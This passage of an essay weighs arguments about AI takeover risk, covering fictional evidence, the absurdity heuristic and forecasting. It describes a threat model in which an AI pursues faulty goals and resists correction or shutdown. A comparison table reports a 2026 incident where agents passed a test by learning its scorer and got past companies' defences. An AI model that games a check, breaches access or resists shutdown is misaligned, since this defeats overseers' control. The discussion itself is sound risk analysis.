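Advocates can make the opposite mistake. Tversky and Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a bare statement contained in it, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. A vivid account of an AI takeover may therefore persuade an audience better than the core claim does, although every added detail makes the account less likely. Steinberg's question, "But how, exactly?", is hard for advocates to answer because any specific answer is improbable and a vague one sounds evasive. They can give one route as an example and say roughly how much of the total probability it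 carries. Showing that this route is unlikely would not then refute the total, but finding the same fault in every route would.

The same multiplication can also count against the core claim when the harm depends on every step. In the usual threat model, the system has to acquire faulty goals, become more capable than people and resist correction. If each of these had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, all three would hold one time in eight. That is a legitimate way to argue that the risk is low, and it has nothing to do with films. A step is essential if the harm would not follow without it. Resisting correction is essential because people could simply switch off a system that didn't resist, whereas the hunting machines are a story detail because people could still lose control without them.

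### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, gave the standard criticism of reasoning from films. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to the entry *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* on the forum LessWrong. He later published an essay about it there, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). The fallacy is drawing conclusions about the world from statements that somebody "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". In the essay, Yudkowsky complains that when he brought up advanced AI, people replied more than half the time by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

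Yudkowsky's main argument is that a storyteller cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster can give the stock market a 60 per cent chance of rising and a 40 per cent chance of falling, but a novelist has to choose one. To show how strange a story with probabilities would be, he writes a scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. Even a writer who thinks hard about the future has to pick a single line of events and fill it with details nobody could know.

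A commenter suggested that an author could choose events at random with role-playing dice. Yudkowsky answered that this does not help. A forecaster who gives the market a 60 per cent chance of rising, but rolls a die and then predicts a fall, has discarded the forecast.

He also argues that a film presents one possibility out of a vast number without any evidence for choosing it, and he measures the evidence needed in bits. One bit doubles the odds on a possibility, which is enough to rule out half of a set of equally likely alternatives. A claim that takes 100 bits to pick out is one among 2¹⁰⁰ alternatives, or roughly a million trillion trillion. After 98 bits, four are left, and a few more bits would settle which is true. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to narrow the alternatives to a few, before anyone asks whether a particular one is true. Someone who begins with "Will AIs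 put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. A screenwriter chose the capsules, and people consider them because they have seen the film.

The figure of 100 bits is rhetorical, since nobody has counted the details in *The Matrix*. But the argument agrees with the calculation for *The Terminator*, where each detail with a 50 per cent chance lowers the scenario's probability by one bit. The argument is therefore strong against a film with many details and much weaker against the core claim, which has few. An idea from a film can still be correct, but Yudkowsky denies that its appearance in the film is a reason to think it more likely.

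His third complaint is that fiction sets the terms of debate. Journalists, he writes, ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. They don't claim that it will be like *2001*, but either answer accepts the films as the range of possibilities. Starting with *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and a long war, and so of who would win and who ought to. They are then less likely to ask how much AI systems might differ from one another, or how far the outcome depends on the way the first ones are built. This hurts sceptics too, because the strongest doubts about extinction, such as Vermeer's count of nuclear warheads, hardly come up in an argument about cyborgs.

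Some people defend film references as shorthand. One reader of the essay compared them to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. "Have you seen *The Matrix*?" conveys the idea of a simulated world in seconds, but it also brings in the pods and the war. Others accept the comparison to film outright, as the title of a later forum post, "AI Risk is like Terminator", suggests. But a reference can also make an audience stop listening. Another reader had given a talk on whether self-replicating machines might be destroying civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy, an idea familiar from Fred Saberhagen's "berserker" stories. Some listeners who might have worried about other risks to humanity did not take this one very seriously. This is only one speaker's impression, but it is the reaction one would expect from genre-matching.

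Yudkowsky does not recommend ignoring novelists altogether. He admits that he once defended a Vernor Vinge character as though he were real, and concludes that he should have asked why Vinge wrote him that way. An author's choice can be some evidence of what a well-informed person expects. How much depends on whether the author chose the event because it seemed likely or because the plot needed it, and readers usually cannot tell.

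*The Terminator* provides no evidence for or against AI risk, because it records no real attempt to build a powerful AI, whether safe or disastrous. Someone who knew nothing about AI beyond the film would have no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Most of the people Yudkowsky criticises treat a film as evidence for a prediction. When they ask whether building a very smart AI didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, he replies that they might as well ask about a nuclear war on Alpha Centauri. People who dismiss a risk because it "only happens in films" make the same mistake in reverse, by treating films as cases in which the event turned out not to be real.

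### Good-story bias

Nick Bostrom described a related error in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, five years before Yudkowsky's essay. He supposes that people get much of their sense of what is realistic from television, films and novels. If they do, scenarios that make good stories will seem familiar, and therefore more likely than they are. He calls this good-story bias. His example is humanity suddenly dying out, without warning or replacement. He thinks this may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but few people make films about it because it would be dull to watch. Audiences may then find it too far-fetched to take seriously.

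Bostrom recommends raising one's confidence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. He expects this correction to shift probability towards the disasters that are hardest to turn into a story, and possibly to raise the estimate of total risk. In the same paper, he describes the danger from AI in one plain sentence, as a badly programmed superintelligence taking over and pursuing the faulty goals its makers gave it by mistake. His correction makes scenarios with heroes and a robot army less probable, but leaves the probability of this one more or less unchanged.

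Bostrom's advice to trust dramatic scenarios less gives sceptics less support than it may seem to, because it corrects an error that a person may or may not have made. Suppose, again with invented figures, that films have doubled the odds one reader gives to an AI takeover, from 1:9 (10 per cent) to 2:9 (about 18 per cent). Halving the odds brings this reader back to 10 per cent. A second reader also began at 10 per cent, but films did not affect the estimate. If this reader halves the odds, they fall to 1:18, or about 5 per cent, which introduces an error. A third reader's estimate is already too low because the idea sounds like a film, and following Bostrom's advice would lower it further.

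Bostrom presents the bias as a consequence of a supposition and does not show that it exists. He calls the psychology of risk perception "an active but rather messy field". Experiments on imagining events give him some support, but they did not use films, and a famous film could also make a claim less believable. To correct for a film's influence, you would have to know whether it had made the claim more or less believable to you.

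### Do stories and warnings share a cause?

A warning's resemblance to fiction may be weak evidence in its favour, rather than no evidence at all. Perhaps writers tell stories about dangerous machines for the same reason that researchers warn about them, which is that the core claim is plausible. Plausible things happen more often than implausible ones. If novelists tend to choose plausible dangers, fiction will have depicted a larger share of the dangers that turn out to be real than of those that don't, and the likelihood ratio will be above 1.

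Stanway gives some support to the first part of this, attributing the genre's successful predictions to logical extrapolation from the science and technology of the day, including rocketry, nuclear physics and communications. During the Second World War, American intelligence services investigated the editor and writers of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* because some of their stories came uncomfortably close to the secret project to build an atomic bomb. The physics that made such a bomb conceivable was public, so the writers could reason from some of the same facts as the physicists.

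But writers draw on what experts believe at the time, and experts can be wrong. In the magazines Stanway searched, more than half the mentions of the constellation name "Cygni" refer to one pair of stars, 61 Cygni. In 1942, astronomers thought wobbles in the pair's orbit might be evidence of a giant planet, and science fiction writers became interested too. Later measurements ruled the planet out, and nobody has confirmed one there since. The stories and the astronomers' belief both came from a mistaken reading of the data.

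If fiction is more likely to depict a danger when there is a sound case for it, the depiction is some evidence that the danger is real, but a rough calculation suggests that the evidence is weak. Suppose a sound case existed in advance for 70 per cent of the dangers that proved real and 50 per cent of those that did not. Suppose also that fiction depicts 60 per cent of the dangers with a sound case and 40 per cent of the rest, since a good plot does not need one. Fiction will then have depicted 54 per cent of the real dangers (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) and 50 per cent of the unreal ones (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4). The likelihood ratio is 1.08, so learning that fiction depicts a danger would raise its probability from 10 per cent to just under 11 per cent.

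Even this small gain disappears for a reader who has studied the arguments. On these assumptions, among dangers with a sound case behind them, fiction depicts 60 per cent of the real ones and 60 per cent of the others, so the ratio is exactly 1. The stories were only an indirect sign that a sound case existed, so they add nothing for someone who has examined the case itself.

Stories about machines replacing people also began long before computers, which is a problem for the shared-cause view. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants ban machines after concluding that they are "ultimately destined to supplant the race of man". Nobody in 1872 had a technical case about AI to draw on, and the theme may have lasted mainly because it makes good stories. But Butler's characters do have an argument, which is that machines improve much faster than plants and animals do. Readers can judge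 that argument on its merits, just as they could if Butler had put it in an essay.

Films can also influence warnings. If some people warn about AI only because films gave them the idea, their unfounded warnings will resemble films, and the ratio will fall below 1. This is the best reason to count resemblance against a warning. But its effect is also limited, because the ratio cannot be lower than the share of true predictions that fiction had depicted. If that share is one half, then even if every false warning came from a film, the ratio would be one half, and a 10 per cent probability would fall only to about 5 per cent.

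## When unfamiliarity counts against a claim

A warning can seem absurd simply because nothing like it has ever happened, even if it doesn't remind anyone of a film. Lack of precedent is a more serious reason for doubt than a likeness to *The Terminator*. Nobody has ever woken up able to fly, which is an excellent reason to expect that nobody will tomorrow. But nobody had split an atom before physicists did it, so a lack of precedent can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the process that would have to produce the event.

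### Where the absurdity heuristic fails

Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) is the usual starting point. He accepts that the heuristic usually works, since very few objects fall upwards, and asks when people can predict the exceptions. He describes three situations in which the heuristic becomes absurdity bias.

Sometimes people know the underlying laws and still judge by appearances. A rising helium balloon looks wrong to anyone who has only watched stones and cups fall. Someone who can calculate how fast it should rise ought to trust the calculation completely, though many people would hesitate until they saw the balloon go up. Yudkowsky's historical example is Lee de Forest, an American radio pioneer who was charged with fraud in 1913 over shares in his Radio Telephone Company. His accusers cited his "absurd and deliberately misleading" statements that radio would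 soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, but he was right about that. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, looked into the case and found that de Forest was acquitted but his partners were not, so the technology may have been sound and the sale of shares still crooked.

People can make the same mistake without knowing any law, by letting a surface rule outweigh indirect evidence. Yudkowsky mentions studies in which extra spending on medicine had no effect on health. Many people reject these studies because they know that medicine cures. There can be good reasons to doubt the studies, but that belief doesn't justify rejecting them unread.

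The remaining situation matters most for AI. The heuristic applies a past rule to the future, which fails if the process stops following its surface rules in the meantime. Yudkowsky thinks that society doesn't follow its surface rules for as long as fifty years, so the future usually looks absurd in advance. But he sets a limit, since he knows of no twentieth-century event, however absurd it would have seemed in the nineteenth, that broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already had in 1850. One reader objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists saved the law by counting mass as a kind of energy. So even a very well-tested law may need amending, though the amended law rules out perpetual-motion machines just as firmly.

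### Worse than an even guess?

Yudkowsky then goes much further, writing that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy", and that people would have done better to say "I don't know". Maximum entropy here means spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, which for a yes-or-no question is 50 per cent each way.

Readers soon replied that Yudkowsky had looked only at the surprises that came true. One agreed that people a hundred years ago had been wrong to find some later events absurd, but called these "a highly self-selected sample", because a fair sample would include everything that looked absurd, and most of that never came about. Astral Codex Ten readers made the same point about 1901, when a story about the internet would have sounded mad, but so would countless other stories, very few of which came true. The magazine GOOD has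 a similar weakness when it compares doubts about the future of AI with the rejection of evolution by people who find it silly to have a monkey for an ancestor, since evolution is one absurd-sounding idea that survived. Another of Yudkowsky's readers quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. Luu avoided this kind of selection in his study of futurists by taking the names from Wikipedia's list rather than choosing them himself.

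To compare "absurd" with an even guess, we need a way to score forecasts. The logarithmic score gives a penalty that depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

penalty in bits = −log₂(probability given to what happened).

A forecaster who says 50 per cent pays 1 bit whatever happens. One who says 1 per cent pays 0.0145 bits if the event does not happen and 6.64 bits if it does. If events of that kind happen a fraction *f* of the time, the two forecasters pay the same on average when

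6.64*f* + 0.0145(1 − *f*) = 1,

which gives *f* = 0.149. Saying 1 per cent therefore beats saying 50 per cent unless such events happen more than about 15 per cent of the time. The threshold falls as the forecaster becomes more confident.

| Stated probability | Penalty if the event does not happen | Penalty if it happens | Beats 50% unless such events happen more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 27% of the time |
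| 1% | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 15% of the time |
| 0.1% | 0.001 bits | 9.97 bits | 10% of the time |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | 19.93 bits | 5% of the time |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | never |

It is hard to believe that 15 per cent of everything people have called absurd came true. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore probably false if "absurd" means a 1 per cent chance. He is right if it means "impossible", because the penalty is infinite if even one "impossible" thing happens.

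A reader who took his side pointed out how much a forecaster's score suffers when an "absurd" event happens. Suppose that "absurd" means a 1 per cent chance and that one such event in ten happens. Over ten events, a forecaster who said 1 per cent each time gave the actual results a combined probability of about 0.009. Saying 10 per cent would have given them about 0.039, roughly four times as high. Saying 50 per cent would have given them only about 0.001, so the first forecaster was badly overconfident but still did better than an even guess.

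The psychologist Philip Tetlock has come closest to measuring the rate. In a 2005 book he analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts on subjects such as politics and economics. About 15 per cent of the events they had given little or no chance happened, according to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*. If "little or no chance" meant 1 per cent, the experts did almost exactly as well as someone who always said 50 per cent. But Tetlock's questions mostly concerned the next one, three or five years, and a researcher had thought each of them worth asking, so the events they covered probably happen more often than absurd events in general. Tetlock and his colleagues also complain, in *Long range subjective probability*, that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

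The reader who first raised the sampling problem later distinguished two meanings of "absurd", which settles much of the dispute. The word can mean that a claim looks implausible on the surface, or that its probability is below 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent. Surface implausibility is some evidence against a claim, and ignoring it would be a mistake. But for claims about the distant future, it can never justify a probability that low on its own.

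The future can also be absurd even though nearly all absurd predictions fail. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up post on the blog Overcoming Bias explained that it is right to bet against each such prediction but wrong to bet against all of them together. Suppose people can foresee 1,000 absurd developments, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of happening this century. On average, ten will happen, and the chance that none will is roughly 1 in 23,000.

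### Neom and the bottom of every argument

The Line, the best-known part of Saudi Arabia's Neom development project, is a plan for a city in a single structure about 500 metres tall, 200 metres wide and 170 kilometres long. Alexander made fun of it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and a critic wondered whether he was showing the same bias he complains of in others. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he answers that every argument rests at some point on a judgment of absurdity.

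He imagines having carefully calculated that The Line would cost ten times its budget. That would rule out the plan only if the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else, which he would be treating as too obvious to need proof. He could study the cost of existing Saudi buildings, but that would assume the Saudis aren't hiding a marvellous construction technology, and his only argument against such a conspiracy is that it would be absurd. Each new argument brings a new assumption, so he would never finish if he questioned them all, though it would be closed-minded to question none.

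Following Alexander's chain is still worthwhile, even though it ends in a judgment of absurdity. "They have no secret technology" is a much safer assumption than "a city can't be that shape", because a secret of that size would leave traces in trade, in patents and on building sites. Each step replaces a doubtful assumption with a better one, so the conclusion depends less on the judgment of absurdity at the end.

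Alexander suggests that writers stop at the first level their audience accepts. They can mock Neom to readers who already think it ridiculous, as long as they are describing the project and not claiming to settle a dispute about it. When he was young, Alexander read a book defending extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but the ones he found only laughed at the idea, which was no help to someone trying to make up his mind. By this standard, "that's science fiction" is a poor answer to a warning about AI, because people disagree about the warning.

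A person thinking alone has no audience to set the level, so Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. One is to check your calibration by writing down predictions and counting how many come true. If a third of the things you put at 1 per cent happen, you are dismissing claims too soon, and on the logarithmic score you would do more than twice as badly as someone who always said 50 per cent. He also suggests reconsidering when someone you trust asks you to, and occasionally checking a belief you feel sure of. Finally, you can ask why a claim came to your attention. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can forget about it. The Line deserves at least a moment's thought because a government says it is feasible, so a sceptic ought to explain why that government would spend $500 billion on nonsense. Alexander thinks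 a ruler's megalomania and other people's fear of dissent explain it well enough. He admits that this comes close to Bulverism, which is explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that it is false.

Research on forecasting supports two of these remedies. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than individuals in the project, which was Tetlock's entry in a tournament run for American intelligence agencies. The figure probably refers to the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome. In a master class for Edge (2015), Tetlock named interaction and training among the four main causes of good performance. But calibration needs outcomes to check against, so people cannot yet check whether their sense of the absurd is reliable about AI in 2050.

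### Five questions for an unfamiliar claim

Rob Bensinger's *Reality is weirdly normal* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of normality. Everything that happens is normal by the laws of nature, but very little of it is familiar to human beings, whose minds are suited to one small environment. Bensinger argues that some people confuse the two when they appeal to a scientific outlook to dismiss an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability. They reason that the universe runs on fixed laws, so nothing truly unusual has ever happened, and that an intelligence explosion won't happen because it sounds unusual.

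One of his readers separated surprise at an event from surprise at a model. If your neighbour wins the lottery, you are surprised, but you need not change your mind about how lotteries work. If he won it every week, you would. An unfamiliar claim deserves real suspicion when accepting it would mean giving up a model that has passed many tests. To find out whether it would, one can ask these questions in order:

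1. Does the claim break a well-tested law?
2. Is the process behind it stable over the period in question?
3. How large, and how relevant, is the record in which the event never happened?
4. How did the claim come to anyone's attention?
5. Can people check its steps separately?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the others hardly matter. If it is no, how far a record can be trusted depends on how stable its subject is. Tides follow the same pattern for centuries, while prices and fashions change. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and his colleagues chose questions about national borders and about which countries would have nuclear weapons, because these change slowly and rarely and have known antecedents. They thought this gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right decades ahead.

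The size of the record can be put into a formula, Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* comparable trials, and you knew nothing about its frequency beforehand, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

After 10,000 trials without the event, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000. After ten, it gives 1 in 12. After none, it gives one half, which represents complete ignorance. The estimate's reliability depends mostly on whether the trials are comparable. Yudkowsky mentions people who live on flood plains and treat the small floods they have seen as the worst that can happen. A long record of small floods is good evidence about small floods but weak evidence about large ones.

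Selection matters because an inventor with shares to sell will make a claim whether or not it is true, and because readers hear odd claims that make good stories more often than dull ones. The fifth question is the most useful to a curious person. An *Astral Codex Ten* reader imagines an educated person in 1900 questioning a time traveller about the supposed future. Enough questions about how things worked would expose an invented future, while the real one would hold up, however strange it sounded at first.

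### A perpetual-motion machine and The Line

A perpetual-motion machine that puts out more energy than it takes in would violate conservation of energy. That law has survived an enormous number of tests and a revision to include mass, and the machine could work only if there were an exception that none of those tests detected. The inventor's sincerity and the ingenuity of the design don't matter. A person who has never seen the design can dismiss it and lose almost no points under any rule for scoring predictions.

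Even here, a claim that is almost certainly false can be worth testing. Early this century some engineers reported thrust from the EmDrive, a device meant to propel a spacecraft without expelling anything, which would violate conservation of momentum. One reader of the Neom post guessed that it had about a 1 in 10 million chance of working, but still thought it worth some days or months in a laboratory, because testing it was cheap and the benefit would have been enormous.

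The Line breaks no law of physics, so the case against it depends on the next two questions. Building costs are fairly stable, nobody expects them to fall tenfold in a decade, and there is a long record of large buildings. One reader compared The Line with the Kingdom Centre, a Saudi skyscraper that cost about $850 per cubic metre in 2022 money. At that rate The Line would cost about $14 trillion, nearly 30 times $500 billion. The comparison is crude because much of The Line's volume would be open space between two walls, but even a generous allowance for that leaves a very large gap.

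Another reader compared the plan to the grand designs that the political scientist James C. Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which planners impose a simple shape on a complicated society and fail. The reader also asked who would live there. Saudi families have barely enough children to replace themselves, so the city would need wealthy foreigners, who can already choose Dubai or Abu Dhabi. These objections are separate, so the project could still fail even if a sceptic is wrong about one of them.

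Alexander went further and let the absurdity of the whole plan count against a small part of it. He gave less than a 1 per cent chance that Saudi Arabia would build any structure at least 100 metres high, 100 metres wide and a kilometre long before 2040. He had good evidence against a 170-kilometre city, but much less against a building one kilometre long. The reader who had done the sums calculated that such a building would cost about $8.5 billion at the Kingdom Centre's rate, which the country could easily afford, and put the chance at 50 per cent.

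### Is AI too new for precedent?

Loss of control over AI passes the first question, because no known law of nature prevents a machine from planning better than people do. In 2007 Yudkowsky listed "machines thinking" alongside eggs that unscramble themselves and the dead returning to life as examples of what strikes people as absurd. Physics gives strong reasons to doubt that an egg will unscramble itself, but none to doubt that a machine could think.

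The absurdity heuristic is less reliable when a field is changing quickly. Alexander remarked in 2023 that AI had moved faster since 2017 than most people expected, and a rule learned from one generation of systems may not hold for the next. Some sceptics nevertheless appeal to AI's record so far. As Astral Codex Ten roughly summarises their argument, safety advocates worried about models trained with 10²³ calculations, which turned out to be safe, then about models trained with 10²⁴, which were safe too. If we count each tenfold step as a trial and suppose there have been five safe ones, Laplace's rule puts the chance of disaster at the next step at 1 in 7. That number isn't reliable, since counting individual models instead would give a far smaller one, but the calculation does show that a short record can't by itself make a risk negligible. Someone who believes the danger begins when systems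 surpass people would add that none of these trials was comparable, just as small floods aren't comparable to a large one.

Other sceptics say that AI is too new for any record to help. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes the best-known version of this argument in his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He writes that nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. On this view extinction is a distant possibility, but so are all the others, and he thinks nobody should be impressed that it is on a par with them.

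Alexander's Astral Codex Ten reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The outcome would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, from trade to missionary work, would not show that the chance of their killing us is 1 per cent. That conclusion would require every possibility to be equally likely, and anyone could lower the number by adding more harmless ones to the list.

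Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. He also argues that refusing AI would not bring safety, because the long calm in which most living Americans grew up is ending anyway. But he writes that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, even though he says nobody can predict AI's longer-term effects. If novelty discredits the pessimist's forecast, it discredits his too. His precedents, which include fire and the printing press, are also weak evidence, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to put it on the list.

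Estimates of AI risk based on precedent also depend heavily on the comparison chosen. Alexander supposes that there have been a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which wiped us out, and a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. Laplace's rule gives a risk of about 1 per cent on the first comparison and 93 per cent on the second. The second comparison is biologically doubtful, since a species can also disappear by evolving into the next. But calling AI an invention rather than a successor assumes much of what the two sides dispute.

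Ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 50 per cent either. Alexander writes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it even odds. That may be reasonable for a sentence made of nonsense words, but it fails for AI. A person could give 50 per cent each to extinction, universal prosperity and very little changing, which adds up to 150 per cent for outcomes that exclude one another. His objection to counting scenarios applies equally to counting just two, that a statement is true and that it is false.

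When a risk is unfamiliar, a wide range of estimates is reasonable, and the average of a wide range is rarely very small. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and an even chance that it is 20 per cent. For making decisions, your probability is the average, a little over 10 per cent. Adding doubt to a confident estimate of 1 in 1,000 nearly always raises it. Doubt also nearly always lowers a confident estimate of 95 per cent, so the argument from novelty counts against advocates who are almost sure of catastrophe too.

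Some sceptics go further and say that an event without precedent can have no probability at all. Tetlock responded to this view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Very clever people had told him that events such as Britain leaving the European Union were unique and impossible to forecast. He collected hundreds of these "allegedly unique events" and found that the best forecasters' probabilities matched the outcomes fairly well. His results refute the idea that unprecedented events can never have useful probabilities, but they don't show that anyone can forecast an AI catastrophe well. Referendums and currency crises resemble past events, and those forecasters were not looking decades ahead.

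The sceptic's better reply is that most specific predictions about a new thing are false. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary of Luu's work, by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of other people's bad ones. Cowen gives a reason to distrust warnings in particular. He argues that because destroying things is easier than creating them, people discussing an open future find disaster easy to describe and have more and more trouble seeing how things would hold together. The longer they talk, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not the danger is real. That is a fair answer to how the claim came to attention, and it should make anyone more careful with a warning whose main strength is that it is easy to imagine.

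The reply works better against detailed scenarios than against the core claim, which covers many routes. Caplan chose his bets, much as Yudkowsky chose his surprises, so his perfect score doesn't measure how often strange things happen. It also doesn't distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk, since someone who bet against either at even odds would usually win. Zvi's *Rock is Strong* retells Alexander's story of a security guard at a pillow shop who hears noises at night. The noise is nearly always the wind, so a guard who assumes this without checking will be right for years but will fail to stop the robbers when they come.

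A sceptic who wants a low estimate therefore has to get it from the fifth question, by showing that an essential step in the usual threat model is very unlikely. The sceptic could examine whether a system with faulty goals would resist correction, or whether one that escaped control could kill everyone. This kind of argument works however new the technology is.

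## How the films compare with the risks researchers describe

A sceptic who wants to show that an essential step in the usual threat model is unlikely first has to separate the essential steps from details that only a film's plot needs. One way is to ask, for each part of a film, whether the threat model includes it and whether the harm would still follow without it.

The table compares eight parts. The threat-model column follows the account Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct. The entry for speed comes from *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. One of its authors told the columnist Ross Douthat that going from systems much like today's to superintelligence could take "a year or possibly less". The last column covers the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

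| Part | Skynet | HAL | Usual threat model | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Protecting itself from people | Completing the mission | A goal slightly different from the one its designers meant | Passing a test, mostly by learning how the scorer worked |
| Consciousness | Becomes self-aware in the second film | Seems to have feelings, but the crew cannot tell | Not needed | Unknown |
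| Malice | None in the first two films | None | Not needed | No sign of it |
| Physical form | Military network with missiles, robots and cyborgs | Computer that runs a spacecraft | Software, with or without robots | Software on OpenAI's computers |
| Speed | Self-aware 25 days after going online | No growth in ability, but acts soon after the crew discuss disconnecting it | A year or less to superintelligence, in the fast version | Several days, with no leap in ability |
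| How even the contest is | Fairly even, and people nearly win | One astronaut beats it | Very uneven once the system can out-plan people | Agents got past two companies' defences, then lost access |
| Resistance to being switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a means to its goal | Not seen, and some agents ended their own runs |
| Human decision to hand over control | People take human decisions out of strategic defence | People let HAL run the ship | People rely on capable systems, though a system might also take control | OpenAI relaxed safeguards, but nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face |

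The risk researchers describe doesn't require consciousness, malice or robots. In *Domination*, Butterick explains Bostrom's paperclip maximizer by saying that an AI needs no "evil sentience" to consume the planet, because it could do so while pursuing some other goal. Describing a goal incompletely is also an easier mistake to make than creating a malignant mind. The films are more reassuring in one respect, since they show a more even contest between humans and AI than researchers do.

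### A quarrel among people who warn about AI

Many people who worry about AI dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*. In March 2021 Matthew Yglesias played a clip from the second film on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper said AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*. She thought the fiction had damaged work on the risk, because people picture armed robots that hate humanity and find that ridiculous. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris called the fear of spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

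In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called skluug published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not". It argues that people who deny the resemblance have misremembered the films. In the first film, a resistance fighter explains that the defence computers "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, Skynet learns so fast that its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Nobody in either scene mentions hatred. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL turns on the crew because it believes that disconnecting it would endanger the mission. Other films do portray machines that hate humans, such as *The Matrix*, in which a machine agent calls humanity a plague.

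In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias backed the post and noted that Skynet's motive changes slightly between the first two films. In the first, Skynet concludes that everybody is a threat, while in the second the threat is real because its operators are trying to kill it. Skynet then fires its missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack that it expects will destroy its enemies at home.

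On motive and malice, the post describes Skynet and HAL more accurately than Piper and Harris did. But Piper was talking about what people remember. Yglesias concedes that most viewers think of Arnold Schwarzenegger in a fight, and that the part resembling AI risk happens off screen. He would tell a stranger that AI safety is "basically" about the Terminator problem, then immediately add that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns. The worry is that a system assigned to defend a country will decide that humanity is the threat.

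skluug allows that time travel is absurd and that the films barely show superintelligence. The machines never do anything especially clever, probably because there would be no film if people stood no chance. If that is the objection, the post says, advocates should call the real risk worse than *Terminator* instead of unlike it.

Some researchers have other kinds of catastrophe in mind, and the post examines how Vox reported two scenarios by Paul Christiano. In the first, people slowly lose control of society as machines pursue whatever is easy to measure. In the second, AI systems seek influence. Drawing on these scenarios, Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*. He took "influence" to mean persuasion, of the kind a company founder uses on investors. Christiano agreed with a commenter that this was a mistake. He meant influence over resources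 in general, with control of the military as "a central example", and he said the second scenario "really is more like Terminator". Matthews also wrote that people built Skynet to slaughter people, which is not the plot of the film. In a reply under the post, someone who appears to be Matthews admits they haven't seen the film for a while and promises to be clearer about influence.

In the post, skluug guesses that advocates deny the likeness because people find the film silly and advocates don't want AI risk to seem silly too. skluug calls this dishonest, though not deliberately so, because a speaker should care first about whether a comparison is true. Denying the likeness may also backfire. People find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity, so if an advocate denies the likeness and then describes machines exterminating humanity, listeners will wonder whether they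 have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. skluug recommends admitting with good humour that the claim sounds crazy, and then standing by it.

It also argues that films can help a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how two asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out a few years after a comet hit Jupiter, around the time work on asteroids was winning support from both American parties. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this with other risks. People had also just watched a real collision on the news, which gave asteroid campaigners an advantage that AI campaigners lacked in 2022.

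No one in this debate tested a message on an audience. Piper may be right that some listeners laugh at the film, and skluug may be right that others distrust a denial of the resemblance. But anyone can check the accuracy of the comparison against the scripts. A fair answer to "Is it like *The Terminator*?" is that the threat model resembles the film in why the machine turns on people, but differs in most of what happens afterwards.

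### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

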